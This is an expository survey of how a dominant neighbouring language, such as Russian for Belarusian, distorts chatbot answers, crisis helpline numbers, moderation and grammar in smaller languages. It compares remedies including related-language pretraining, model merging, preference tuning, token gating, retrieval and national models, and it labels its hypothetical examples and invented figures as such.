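A test that counts refusals cannot detect a helpline number that doesn't work where the user lives. Even in English, a model can avoid harmful content and still fail to offer practical help. *DistressBench* (2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, written by clinicians and crisis counsellors. The median score was 94.5% for avoiding harmful content and 70.3% for offering practical resources. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it still left out at least one resource or safety step that the clinicians had specified.

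Researchers in Poland sent chatbots messages that suggested a risk of suicide. According to Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis*, most of the chatbots gave emergency numbers for the United States, and only just over half gave the right number after learning the user's location. Scienceline reports that 18 of the 23 chatbots that suggested emergency care gave wrong numbers at first. Because the wrong numbers were for the United States, the study is not evidence of a neighbouring country's influence.

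Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, cite a report that Canadian accountants had to correct AI tax advice based on US rules. This fits the idea that a dominant neighbour's rules can displace local ones. But much of Canada shares its language with the United States, so the error could have occurred without one language influencing another.

No comparable study seems to cover a smaller language and its dominant neighbour. The following cases are illustrations, not documented errors:

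- **Crisis line.** Someone in Ghent asks for help in Dutch. Flanders has its own suicide line, 1813, listed in Find Helpline's *Zelfmoordlijn 1813*, but the model gives 113, the number for the Netherlands. Both places use Dutch, so even a model that identifies the language perfectly could make this mistake.
- **Medicine.** An Estonian asks which painkiller to buy, and the model recommends a Russian brand that no Estonian pharmacy sells. Online health information reflects national policies and practices, as *Do LLMs Provide Consistent Answers to Health-Related Questions across Languages?* (2025) points out, so a model that relies on Russian text may learn Russian practice.
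- **Law.** A Belarusian employee asks how much notice an employer must give. The model replies in good Belarusian with the period set by Russian law.
- **Word meaning.** A user writes in Belarusian on a Monday that a headache started on *niadzielia*, which means Sunday. Russian *nedelya* means "week", and a model that follows it may think the headache has lasted a week. The confusion could also work the other way. If the model tells the user to take antibiotics for a *niadzielia*, meaning a week, a reader who knows only Belarusian might stop after a day.

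The first three errors concern facts about a country, and software can prevent some of them without improving the model's language. OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* explains that the company chooses which helplines to display based on the user's location. This should give a user in Ghent the Flemish line whatever language they write in. However, a number the model writes in its own answer may still be wrong, and another company's app built on the same model may not have this feature. Knowing the user's location also doesn't help with the word *niadzielia*.

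### Moderation software

Moderation software, which companies use to flag abusive posts and dangerous requests, could also confuse similar words. In older Belarusian literature, *žyd* is the ordinary word for a Jew, while Russian *zhid* is a slur. A program trained mostly on Russian might flag a quotation from a Belarusian classic. Many Belarusians now avoid *žyd*, probably in part because of the Russian meaning, so flagging it in a new post could be correct.

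Nobody seems to have published a test of such errors between close languages. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found that hate-speech detection was particularly poor outside European languages, but it was also worse in English than in several other European languages, so the amount of available text does not fully explain the differences. On average, 38% of the tweets that the detection programs rated most hateful were only offensive, with vulgar or aggressive wording but no attack on a protected group. If rude words alone can cause a false alarm, a harmless word that looks like a rude word in a neighbouring language might also cause one.

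Tools built with local data can do better. Lemofouet and colleagues describe SEALGuard, a filter trained on harmful prompts in nine languages, which raised the rate of successful defence in South-East Asian languages by 48% compared with Llama Guard. They also describe LionGuard 2, which was made for Singapore and trained on data that includes the local mixture of English and other languages. Its developers found that adding simple translations to the training data made the tool perform worse. These results support the use of local data, but they don't show that a neighbour's language caused the older tools' mistakes.

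Researchers could also start from local rules. *BabelSafe* (2026), a moderation test with 51,000 examples, takes its definitions of harm from 17 regional regulatory sources and treats French and Canadian French separately. All its languages are large, but the same approach could keep Belarusian rules separate from Russian ones.

To test for a neighbouring language's influence, researchers could write harmless Belarusian sentences containing words that resemble Russian insults, then make a second version with equally common words that don't. If a model wrongly flagged the original sentences more often, that would suggest Russian influence, especially if a model trained without Russian did not show the same difference. The test should also include Belarusian insults that look harmless in Russian, because a model that relies on Russian might miss them.

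### Matched questions about one country

Wang and Suresh developed a method that researchers could adapt to neighbouring languages. They wrote 60 short prompts that named no country, on matters such as unemployment insurance, and gave them to seven models in English and Chinese. A bilingual annotator labelled each of the 2,520 answers with the country whose rules it followed. A second person labelled 150 of them and agreed with the first on 83.3%.

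When the prompt required a single answer, 74.5% of the English answers followed US rules and 53.3% of the Chinese answers followed China's. Otherwise, many answers compared several countries or stayed general. All seven models showed the same tendency, including those from American and Chinese companies. Both languages are large, so the study does not measure what happens when a model has little text in the user's language.

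A version for Belarusian would ask the same questions in Belarusian, Russian and an unrelated large language such as Turkish. Each question would name Belarus, so that the correct answer was the same in every language. The questions would have to cover matters on which Belarusian, Russian and US rules differ. The ambulance number would be useless, for example, because it is 103 in both Belarus and Russia. Researchers could also sort the mistakes into categories such as confusing jurisdictions, swapping rules and citing the wrong law, which come from *CrossLex* (2026), a test of legal reasoning about China, California and Germany.

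It would also be useful to ask the questions in Galician, which has about as much web text as Belarusian but no close connection to Russian. The invented figures below show the percentage of answers that follow each country's rules.

| Language of the question | Belarus | Russia | United States | General or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 55 | 25 | 5 | 15 |
| Russian | 72 | 18 | 2 | 8 |
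| Turkish | 62 | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| Galician | 50 | 11 | 14 | 25 |

In this example, the model gives Russian rules for Belarus in 10% of its Turkish answers, so it sometimes confuses the two countries even when the question is in an unrelated language. The figure rises to 25% in Belarusian. A general weakness in languages with little text cannot explain most of this increase, because the figure is only 11% in Galician, which also has little text. The 14-point difference between Belarusian and Galician would be good evidence of interference from Russian.

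The researchers could then repeat the questions without naming Belarus, which is closer to how people write. Answering a question in Belarusian with Russian rules would still normally be a mistake, although the model could reasonably ask where the user lives. The same rules might be correct if the question were in Russian.

Testing refusals requires a separate set of prompts, with some requests that would be dangerous in any country and some harmless ones that only sound dangerous. If closeness to Russian helps, the model should tell the two apart better in Belarusian than in Galician. The harmless requests are needed because a model that refused everything in Belarusian would score well if only refusals were counted.

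## Reducing interference while keeping the benefits of a related language

The neighbouring language that causes interference is often also the one that most helps a model learn the smaller language. In the invented comparison of two Belarusian models, adding Russian text instead of Turkish cut the total number of errors by a third but quadrupled the number that looked Russian. A developer who removed all Russian from the training data would avoid this interference but lose the overall reduction in errors.

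### Faroese and its relatives

Kunz and colleagues measured how much related languages help a Faroese model. They took two small English models, with 135 and 360 million parameters, and trained copies of each on Danish, Icelandic, Swedish or one of the two Norwegian standards. They then trained every copy on 95 million words of Faroese, going through the text five times. They trained a control model on Faroese without training it on a related language first. They ran the experiment on each model twice, once training every parameter and once using LoRA, which gave four set-ups.

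They also tried merging, which combines separately trained models into one. Subtracting the English model's parameters from those of, say, the Icelandic model leaves the changes that Icelandic made. A weighted sum of these changes goes back into the English model:

merged model = English model + Σ weight × (model for one language − English model)

The merging method, TIES, keeps only half of each model's changes. Where training on two languages changes a parameter in opposite directions, TIES follows the stronger direction. Merging lets a developer give Icelandic more weight than Danish without repeating the expensive training. The merged model then gets the same Faroese training as the other models.

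The table shows the results for the larger model when all its parameters were trained. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token of a Faroese text, so lower is better. The other columns give accuracy on pairs of correct and incorrect versions, scored as in Chen and Jumelet's grammar test.

| Training before Faroese | Perplexity | Grammar | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
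| English only | 4.20 | 89.2 | 66.3 |
| Danish | 3.74 | 90.2 | 74.3 |
| Icelandic | 3.69 | 91.5 | 73.3 |
| Merged, with most weight on Icelandic | 3.63 | 90.9 | 76.6 |
| All five languages together | 4.01 | 89.5 | 72.7 |

Each of the five languages lowered perplexity in all four set-ups. Scores on the test pairs also improved in most cases. Icelandic beat English alone in 17 of 20 comparisons on grammar but only 11 of 20 on comprehension.

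Icelandic helped most with grammar overall. Its verbs agree with their subjects, unlike those of Danish, Norwegian and Swedish, and it was the best single language for agreement in three of the four set-ups. But with every parameter trained, Icelandic added less than two points, or only about four of the test's 232 pairs, and with LoRA, the control models scored exactly as well. Danish was slightly ahead of Icelandic on comprehension, perhaps because the models had seen more than twice as much Danish.

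When Kunz and colleagues trained every parameter, merging gave the lowest perplexity, but only by a small margin. With LoRA, merged models did worse than most single-language models, and training on all five languages together worked best.

The adapted models were good at Faroese forms but weak at much else. All of them beat the 8-billion-parameter version of the multilingual model Apertus on the average grammar score, but Apertus was far better at translating from English into Faroese.

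None of these tests counts Danish or Icelandic forms. The incorrect sentences mostly contain swapped or missing words, wrong verb endings or misplaced verbs, so a model could do well on them and still write *lokaliserendre*. Kunz and colleagues kept the other languages out of the Faroese stage because they feared mixing the texts would lead to language confusion. Their models still produced summaries that mixed languages, which suggests that ending training with Faroese text is not enough to prevent it.

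### Help from a language that is not dominant

The most helpful language need not be the dominant neighbour. Kunz and colleagues repeated the experiment with Upper Sorbian, a Slavic language of eastern Germany, and Northern Sámi, a Uralic language of northern Scandinavia. Czech and Polish lowered perplexity in Sorbian more than German did, although all Sorbs speak German. Finnish and Estonian did more for Sámi than Norwegian and Swedish. Developers working on these two languages could get most of the help without adding more text in the dominant one. (Czech might then leave traces of its own in the Sorbian.)

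Developers of Belarusian models have a harder choice, because Russian is both related and dominant. Ukrainian and Polish are obvious alternatives. Both have less text than Russian but far more than Belarusian.

To build the Slovene model GaMS3, Vreš, Arčon and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 3 further on text that was about a fifth Croatian, Bosnian and Serbian (*Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language*, 2026). They cite earlier studies in which adding related languages improved Slovene, and they also wanted the model to cope with text that mixes languages. GaMS3 outperformed the original Gemma on Slovene benchmarks, on translation from English and in user votes. None of these measures is designed to count Croatian words in the model's Slovene, so the added languages may have increased interference without affecting the results.

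The difference in error rates between two trilingual models that Gamallo and colleagues adapted to Galician is probably not evidence of interference from Portuguese. The first was derived from a multilingual foundation model that included Portuguese, and the second from an English one. Six linguists found errors of form in 41% of the first model's continuations and 22% of the second's, but also in 27% of the texts that people had written. Nearly all the errors in the human texts were punctuation mistakes, which the models apparently copied.

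### Learning from the model's own sentences

Post-training a model on translated answers can make its writing less natural. One alternative is to post-train it only on sentences it has written itself. In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) tried this for Bokmål, the more widely used written standard of Norwegian.

They started with a model that had already had extensive training on Norwegian text, and used 1,000 English examples to teach it the format of a conversation. The model then wrote eight answers to each Norwegian prompt, and a second model scored them for qualities such as correctness and safety. Each answer's score was compared with the others in its group:

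advantage = (score − average of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight

Training made answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. For comparison, Samuel and colleagues trained the same Norwegian model to reproduce machine-translated answers.

Five native speakers compared the fluency of answers to 100 prompts. In 67.5% of the pairs, counting ties as half, they preferred the model that had learned from its own answers. That model also won 91.8% of its comparisons with Mistral Nemo, the judge model that had scored its answers. A judge with poor Norwegian can evidently still help train a fluent model, because it only scores the answers and doesn't write them. In a further test with eight judge models, the judges' own fluency scores ranged from 39% to 84%, but the models they helped to train all scored between 92% and 94%.

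The model's automatic fluency score rose from 87.5% at the start of this stage to about 93%, but mainly because it stopped answering in English. The clearer effect was in the comparison model, whose fluency fell as it trained on translated answers.

This method preserves good language but would probably preserve errors too. If the Norwegian model had already been using Danish words, it would have kept producing them during training, and a judge that scored only correctness and safety would not have penalised them. Samuel and colleagues did not count Danish or Swedish forms.

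Preference tuning can also target intrusions directly. *Efficient Training of Robust Traditional Chinese LLaMA-1B on a Single Consumer GPU* (2025) pairs a preferred answer, written by a larger model entirely in Traditional Chinese, with one of the small model's own answers, chosen for faults such as switching languages. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. For Belarusian, the two answers should differ only in the Russian form, or the model may learn unrelated differences in style. The pairs should also include correct Belarusian words that look Russian, such as *plan*, so that the model doesn't learn to avoid them.

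Such tuning can damage other abilities. *Language Confusion Gate* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which one form of preference tuning lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on questions about regional knowledge from 61.4% to 57.3%.

### Restoring a Bavarian construction

A translation from German into Bavarian can be correct and still sound too German. Bavarian repeats the indefinite article around certain modifiers, as in *a recht a fidel Buam* ("quite a jolly boy", literally "a quite a jolly boy"). Standard German does not, so a model that follows the German closely will leave out the repeated article. Searching the translation for German words would not detect this interference, because it consists of a missing Bavarian feature.

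Lin, Thaler and colleagues (2025), in *Construction-Based Reduction of Translationese for Low-Resource Languages*, taught a model the construction by editing its training examples. They had GPT-4 translate Bavarian Wikipedia articles into German. A program then looked for German phrases with an indefinite article, an adjective and a noun, such as *ein heiliger Lebensbaum* ("a holy tree of life"). If the Bavarian sentence had a matching phrase, the program changed *a heiliga Lebnsbaam* to *a recht a heiliga Lebnsbaam* and added *sehr* ("very") to the German. Lin and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on the edited sentences and another on the originals.

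On 141 test sentences, the model trained on edited text used the construction correctly in 70 and missed it in 12. The grammar did not allow it in the other 59. The two raters judged this model's translation better in 103 sentences (73%) and worse in 19. The model had also learned when to leave the construction out, repeating the article in all 200 phrases with a word such as "very" but in only four of 200 without one.

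The model was worse at style. The raters found the construction questionable in 28 of the 70 sentences where the model used it correctly. One, a technical explanation, called the hash sign in a command prompt "a very final hash sign". The program had inserted the construction wherever the grammar allowed, so the model learned to use it in places where a Bavarian would not. Inserting it about as often as Bavarian authors use it, and in the same kinds of text, might reduce the problem.

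The comparison isolates the effect of the edits well, because the two models differed in little else. But the test sentences had been edited in the same way as the training text, which favours the model trained on edited text, and both raters were co-authors of the study. Somebody also has to identify each missing construction, and the method does not fill gaps in vocabulary. For example, Lin and colleagues' model translated German *Kuchen* ("cake") as *Kuchel* ("kitchen") instead of *Kuacha*.

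### Filtering words as the model writes

A filter can block unwanted tokens without changing the model. Zhang and colleagues' Language Confusion Gate is a small network that reads the model's internal state before each token. It predicts which of four groups the next token may come from: Chinese and Japanese characters, Latin letters, symbols, or everything else. If the likely candidates include tokens from a forbidden group, the filter removes them before the software picks one.

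When Qwen3-8B was about to mix languages, its top-ranked token was in the wrong language 57% of the time, but at least one of its top three tokens was in the right language in more than 99% of cases.

Zhang and colleagues trained the gate on the model's own predictions after correcting for an advantage that large languages have. A model's score for a token depends on two lists of numbers, one for the current state (*h*) and one for the token (*e*):

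score = length of *h* × length of *e* × cosine of the angle between them

The cosine measures how well the token fits the context. But the score also depends on the length of the token's vector, *e*, and tokens from large languages tend to have longer vectors, which raises their scores even if they fit no better. In Qwen3-8B, 10.7% of Chinese and Japanese tokens had vectors among the longest 5% in the vocabulary, compared with 0.14% of tokens in the "everything else" group. Dividing each score by the length of *e* removes this advantage, and the gate learns from the corrected ranking.

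Among translations into Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai that should have contained no Latin letters, the gate cut the share that did from 12.1% to 2.0% for Qwen3-8B and from 8.4% to 2.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. Translation quality did not fall. But on texts where Latin letters were acceptable, the gate also cut the share of Qwen's answers that used them from 46% to 26%, below the 38% of human translations that did.

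Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the gate cannot separate two close languages that share a script. Spanish and Galician tokens are in the Latin group. Russian and Belarusian tokens are in the "everything else" group, which the gate never blocks, so it would let every Russian word through.

A finer version would need a language label for each token, but shared words such as *verbo* belong to more than one language, and a Russian word may consist of pieces that Belarusian also uses. The correction for length would probably also help less because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, length cannot explain confusion between two languages whose tokens are both short or both long.

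### Prompts and local sources

A user can try to prevent interference with a request such as "Answer in Belarusian, in the official standard, for a reader in Belarus." Naming the language makes the model more likely to answer in it, naming the standard specifies which spelling to follow, and naming the country affects which facts and norms the model uses.

Evidence that prompting reduces interference is uneven. In Chen and Jumelet's tests, one sentence of context in the right language raised the average grammar score by about two points. ChatGPT still slipped into Portuguese when the request specified Galician. When Zhang and colleagues used a prompt that explained language confusion and gave a Korean example, the share of Qwen3-8B's answers with stray Chinese or Japanese characters fell only from 4.5% to 4.2%. Naming the country works better for local knowledge and values, according to studies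 by Veselovsky and colleagues and by Bulté and Rigouts Terryn, but it can make stories more stereotypical.

Retrieval goes further by supplying the facts. The software searches a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the prompt, so the model does not have to rely on what it learned in training. For a question about notice periods in Belarus, it could add the relevant article of the Belarusian labour code. This should prevent the model from giving the Russian rule, if it follows the passage.

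The answer's quality then depends on which sources the developer chooses, as the Latvian election study suggests. Retrieval also cannot make up for a lack of reliable sources.

Retrieval may make answers more accurate but worsen their language. Belarus publishes most of its laws in Russian, so a model answering a legal question in Belarusian would often retrieve Russian text, making Russian words more likely in its answer. Developers could translate important passages into Belarusian and check them in advance, or at least compare the number of Russian forms in answers with and without retrieval.

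### National and regional models

Several countries now have publicly funded models for their own languages. These models have advantages beyond better language quality. For example, a hospital or ministry can run an open model on its own computers and keep its data there.

The Estonian programme is a good example of what such a model can and cannot be expected to improve. Dorkin, Purason and colleagues (2026), in *EstLLM*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on 8.6 billion tokens of Estonian, together with a larger amount of English, computer code, mathematics and sample instructions. The other material was meant to stop the model from forgetting what it could already do. After post-training, mostly in English, they added half of the difference between Meta's own chat version of Llama and its base model:

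final model = Estonian model + 0.5 × (Llama chat model − Llama base model)

This is the same arithmetic as in the Faroese merging, but here it transfers instruction following instead of a language. The table compares the percentage scores of Meta's chat model and the final Estonian model on tests in Estonian.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | EstLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting grammar | 65.7 | 83.1 |
| Noun and adjective endings | 41.7 | 57.8 |
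| Word meanings | 83.4 | 96.2 |
| Trivia | 28.9 | 42.9 |
| National exams | 50.0 | 63.3 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 43.7 | 37.9 |

The model improved at language and knowledge, but on another test it became more likely to choose popular falsehoods. Its score on the English version of that test fell even more, from 52.4% to 36.4%, so the Estonian text probably did not cause the drop. The language tests were multiple-choice, so they did not measure how well the model writes. However, it shared first place with several much larger models in a public ranking based on users' votes on free-form answers.

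A version trained only on Estonian text did worse on the Estonian benchmarks, averaging 51.0% compared with 63.9%. Some of the difference may reflect less training, and human raters had no clear overall preference. Still, the result does not support the idea that removing other languages makes a model better at the smaller one.

Dorkin and colleagues did not specifically evaluate Estonian cultural knowledge, because they had no established benchmark for it. They did not test safety in Estonian, and they warn users not to assume that the model has kept Llama's protections. They had no Estonian data on which answers people prefer, so they used English data for that part of the training. A model can therefore write better Estonian and still follow English speakers' ideas of a good answer.

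The Slovene programme shows that a model can pick up unintended traits from borrowed training material. Vreš and colleagues translated about 80,000 conversations whose answers came from Alibaba's Qwen, and their model began to call itself "Qwen". They found 694 conversations that mentioned the name and regenerated the answers. A name is easy to search for, but assumptions about manners or medical advice in Qwen's answers would be much harder to find. The same stage of training included 459 human-written safety prompts, about half a per cent of the examples.

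Results from other regional models are further reason to assess language, facts and values separately. Lapa, a model adapted for Ukrainian, was more receptive to Russian propaganda than the model it was based on, and none of the six models built for Indian languages leaned significantly towards Indian opinion.

### The remedies compared

The table separates safety from other norms because the evidence differs. "No test found" leaves open the possibility that one exists.

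| Remedy | Form | Meaning | Facts | Norms | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a related language first | Better Faroese grammar | No test found | No test found | No test found | No test found |
| Further training in the smaller language | Better in Estonian, worse in one Ukrainian case | Better in Estonian | Better on Estonian trivia, mixed on propaganda in Ukrainian | No reliable gain in Indian models | Worse in one small Kazakh model |
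| Cleaning the training text | Better Belarusian translations | No test found | No test found | No test found | No test found |
| Preference tuning | More fluent Norwegian | No test found | Less accurate on regional knowledge in one study | No test found | No test found |
| Edited examples | One Bavarian construction restored, sometimes overused | No test found | No test found | No test found | No test found |
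| Filter by script | Works only between scripts | Cannot help | Cannot help | Cannot help | Cannot help |
| Naming the language or country | Small gain | No test found | Helps | Helps | Right emergency number in just over half of cases |
| Retrieval from local sources | No test found, could do harm | No test found | Depends on the sources | No test found | No test found |

The entries under "Form" are less encouraging than they look, because only the tests of the filter and of Zhang and colleagues' prompt counted intrusions directly, and those tests counted only characters from other scripts. The Faroese, Estonian and Norwegian models could have improved without using fewer words from neighbouring languages. Their developers could check by having bilingual readers mark the neighbouring language's forms in text the models produced before and after each remedy.
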